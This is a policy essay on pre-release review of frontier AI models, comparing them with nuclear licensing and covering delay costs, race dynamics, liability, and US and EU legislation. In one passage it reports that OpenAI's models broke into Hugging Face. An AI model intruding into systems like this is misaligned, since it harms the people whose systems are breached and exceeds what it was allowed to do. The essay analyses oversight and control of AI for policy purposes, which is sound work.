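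Regulation accounts for some of the construction cost. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in the cost of US plants from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But regulation may cause some of the indirect expenses, since inspectors and paperwork keep workers waiting, so the study doesn't settle the dispute. The unbuilt reactors are stronger evidence that faster approval alone would not have revived the industry.

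Some critics thought the NuScale review wasn't strict enough. IEER (2023), a think tank often critical of nuclear power, wrote that "serious safety concerns and cost increases" had persisted throughout.

### Deadlines for the NRC

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and lowered the hourly rate it charges developers of advanced reactors. The NRC also charges the lower rate for reviewing related technical reports for the same application. The act allowed the agency to hire some staff directly, pay them more and award bonuses. Like the FDA's fee law, it provided for both more review capacity and faster reviews.

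President Trump's executive order of May 2025 was stricter. It required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to enforce the deadline by capping the fees it could collect. If the agency missed the deadline, it would have to do the remaining work without billing for it. The order also called for staff cuts, though it allowed the NRC to add licensing staff.

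The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power* (2026) found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. That is roughly one in six. Over about the same period, the NRC used its new powers to give 18 employees bonuses totalling $335,000. It had not used them to hire directly or raise pay, partly because it was reorganising and still working out which staff it needed. Its staff planning tool was late, and it expected many more applications to review.

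The NRC's independence has weakened too. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The next month E&E News reported that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence department had already tested. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Ho Nieh, who became chair in 2026, defends the agency's autonomy but says licensing must be faster to meet soaring demand for power.

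Reactor approvals have sped up. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned, and the commission granted a construction permit in March 2026. An NRC official says AI tools have cut months from reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency is also rewriting its licensing and oversight rules to carry out the president's order (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

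Faster decisions might come from better management, better applications or less careful reading. TerraPower's reactor won't run for several years, so it has no safety record to check. Reactors still need an NRC licence, but the White House has changed the conditions under which the agency decides whether to grant one.

### What a week of delay costs an AI company

AI companies would lose money by waiting sooner than reactor builders do, because they already have customers. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, their suppliers and competitors, planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026.

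If one developer earned the whole $100 billion, it would earn about $1.9 billion a week. Hiring 1,000 reviewers at $1 million each, including overheads, would cost it $1 billion a year, about what it earns in half a week.

A week's delay costs the company only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, not its full weekly revenue of $1.9 billion, because customers keep paying for the existing models. If the new model would add 10% to sales, a week's delay costs $190 million, and a delay as long as Anthropic's six weeks costs about $1.2 billion.

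The loss is larger if every later model is delayed as well. Suppose revenue would double over the next year, and a one-week delay pushes all of that growth back by a week. The company gets an extra week at its present revenue of $1.9 billion a week but loses the last week of the year, when it would have earned $3.8 billion, so the delay costs $1.9 billion.

| Assumption | Revenue lost per week of delay | Delay that costs as much as 1,000 reviewers for a year |
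|---|---|---|
| All sales stop | $1.9 billion | Half a week |
| The new model would have added 10% to sales | $0.19 billion | 5 weeks |
| Revenue would have doubled in a year, and all growth slips | $1.9 billion | Half a week |

These are losses of revenue, so the loss of profit would be smaller. Fast-growing competitors could make the loss larger by taking customers who never return.

Capital spending adds to the pressure because chips lose value whether or not a new model is ready. If $740 billion of equipment and buildings lost its value evenly over five years, the four companies would together lose $2.8 billion a week. But they can still earn money from the chips by running existing models, whereas a reactor earns nothing until it has permission to operate.

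### A shortage of people

On any of these assumptions, a company has good financial reason to hire 1,000 reviewers if they would save it several weeks of delay a year. The team in the earlier example needed 70 more people to carefully review eight times as many code changes, so 1,000 would be enough for about 14 such teams. They would cost 1% of the developer's revenue.

Qualified reviewers would be hard to find, because most people who can judge the code and experiments behind a frontier model already work for a company that builds one. Hiring them from a competitor only moves review capacity between companies. A company can add capacity by moving its own engineers from research to review, but an engineer who directs hundreds of agents may be worth much more than $1 million a year to the company, which gives it a reason to leave review to someone less skilled.

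The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that money and permission to spend it don't guarantee enough staff. It could charge applicants for each hour of review, and Congress had let it raise pay, yet its workforce shrank, partly because it left most of its new powers unused. An AI company that complains of a shortage of reviewers may also be partly responsible for it, because it prefers to use qualified people elsewhere.

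### The race between developers

A company may find waiting affordable until it considers its competitors. Suppose there are two developers, and either can rush a model through without careful review. A company that rushes while the other waits takes *B* in profit from its rival. If both rush, neither gains an advantage. Each rushed model also causes expected harm of *H*, mostly to the public, and each developer bears a share *s* of the harm from either model. A developer makes more money by rushing whenever

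*B > s × H*

Let *B* be $10 billion, *H* $40 billion and *s* 10%, so that each rushed model costs each developer $4 billion. The table shows one developer's result.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −$14 billion |
| Developer rushes | +$6 billion | −$8 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $6 billion better off if it rushes. The rival is in the same position, so both rush and each loses $8 billion, although both would have preferred that they both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

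Real developers may see things differently. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals may think the world is safer if it stays ahead, and so not want everyone to wait equally. Another may think *H* is small. The game still explains how companies can sincerely warn of a danger while continuing to create it.

A lead over rivals reduces *B*. If a company is three months ahead, it can wait two weeks and still release its model first. This helps only the leader, and only if it knows how far ahead it is. Its rivals may have stronger models they haven't announced.

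Customers can also reduce *B* by refusing to buy models that no one has reviewed properly. Banks and hospitals might insist on an outside audit, for instance. But buyers can compare benchmark scores much more easily than they can judge a review, and they have no say over models that a company uses only for its own research.

Two developers who expect to face the same choice many times may manage to wait without anyone forcing them. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but rushes every time once the other has rushed. Breaking the agreement then gains $6 billion now and loses $8 billion in every later round. If *δ* (delta) is the value of a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar today, waiting is the better choice when

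*6 ≤ 8 × δ / (1 − δ)*

which holds if *δ* is at least 0.43. Companies usually value next year's profits much more highly than that. The agreement could still fail if a developer can hide its rushing, as it can with a model used internally, or if it thinks that winning once would put it permanently ahead.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm its model causes. In the example, rushing stops being profitable once the developer has to pay for at least 25% of that harm. The law already makes companies pay for some of the damage they cause, but it may be hard to prove which company's model was responsible or that the company was careless.

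A company also can't pay more than it is worth. If the expected harm of $40 billion comes from a 4% chance of $1 trillion in damage, a developer worth $500 billion faces an expected payment of up to $20 billion, which is enough to make it wait. If the same expected harm comes from a 0.4% chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected payment is at most $2 billion, and the developer would rush. Liability therefore does least to deter the rare disasters that most worry people who study AI risk.

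Insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accident, so in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act limited reactor owners' liability. Owners now have to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if damage from an accident at any US plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Together these provide about $16 billion. The fund gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about their rivals' safety, though it would still not cover damage in the trillions of dollars.

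Congress is considering stricter liability. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies. A court applying a duty of care would usually ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, so evidence that its staff had understood the work they approved could help it in court.

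### A shared rule or a visible accident

If enforced, a rule that applies to all developers removes the reward for rushing. This may be why companies ask the government to impose rules they could adopt voluntarily. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, describes the biggest AI companies as "clamoring for regulation". The senator wants independent monitors inside every developer, not just those that volunteer.

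But companies don't necessarily want strict rules. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites legal researcher Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors, with the results described earlier. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill's language on overriding state laws.

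Governments also have to weigh safety review against the risk of falling behind rivals. An early draft of Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI would have required a 90-day review before release. The Next Web reports that Trump cancelled the signing because he worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", and later signed a version with a voluntary 30-day review. A shared rule within one country does little to ease this worry unless foreign rivals also slow down.

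Accidents can quickly raise everyone's estimate of *H* and make it harder for politicians to do nothing. Within days of the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) connects the bill directly to the break-in. But by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

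Laws written after an accident also tend to address that accident. The reforms after the 737 MAX crashes, for example, deal closely with software that moves flight controls. A break-in is a strong reason to improve security, but a flaw that spreads slowly through training data might never cause an event dramatic enough to prompt a law.

### Who can stop an AI model today

Unlike a new drug, an AI model doesn't need a US agency's approval before its developer can sell it. The June executive order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Arnold & Porter (2026) point out that, under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

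In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". In July the White House began deciding which organisations could have early access to the most powerful models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. But an official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases.

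Informal power of this kind is hard for companies to predict and for outsiders to judge. The administration completed its testing framework in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in October it was still unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to blocking a release than to stopping an American company from using a model in its own research.

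The US government has few reviewers of its own and relies on the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Other staff have had to report there informally (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If an agency's testers answer to officials who also want American companies to win the AI race, companies and the public have less reason to trust the testers' verdicts.

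In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and further deadlines follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). There are already too few safety auditors, and the companies will be choosing theirs within a month.

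### What new laws would change

Three bills in Congress would give the government a clear legal power to block dangerous models.

| Law or bill | Approval needed before release? | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| US law today | No | The executive branch, through export controls |
| FRONTIER Act | No | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
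| SAFE AI Act | Government tests come first | The Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | No | The European Commission, within the EU market |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a company could not release an advanced model without permission. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to examine models, so the value of both acts would depend on how those organisations were chosen and paid.

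The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act would need to define that phrase carefully, so that approving work without reading it didn't count.

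The bill's sponsors describe civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If code output kept tripling every year, reviewers would then face about five times as much code as when the law passed.

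Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of allowing it. A drug stays off the market until the company proves its case, whereas Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, so a slow decision would favour release.

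The European Union already has stronger formal powers than the United States. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. An American company could therefore use a new model to help build the next one for months before the Commission had any power to stop it.
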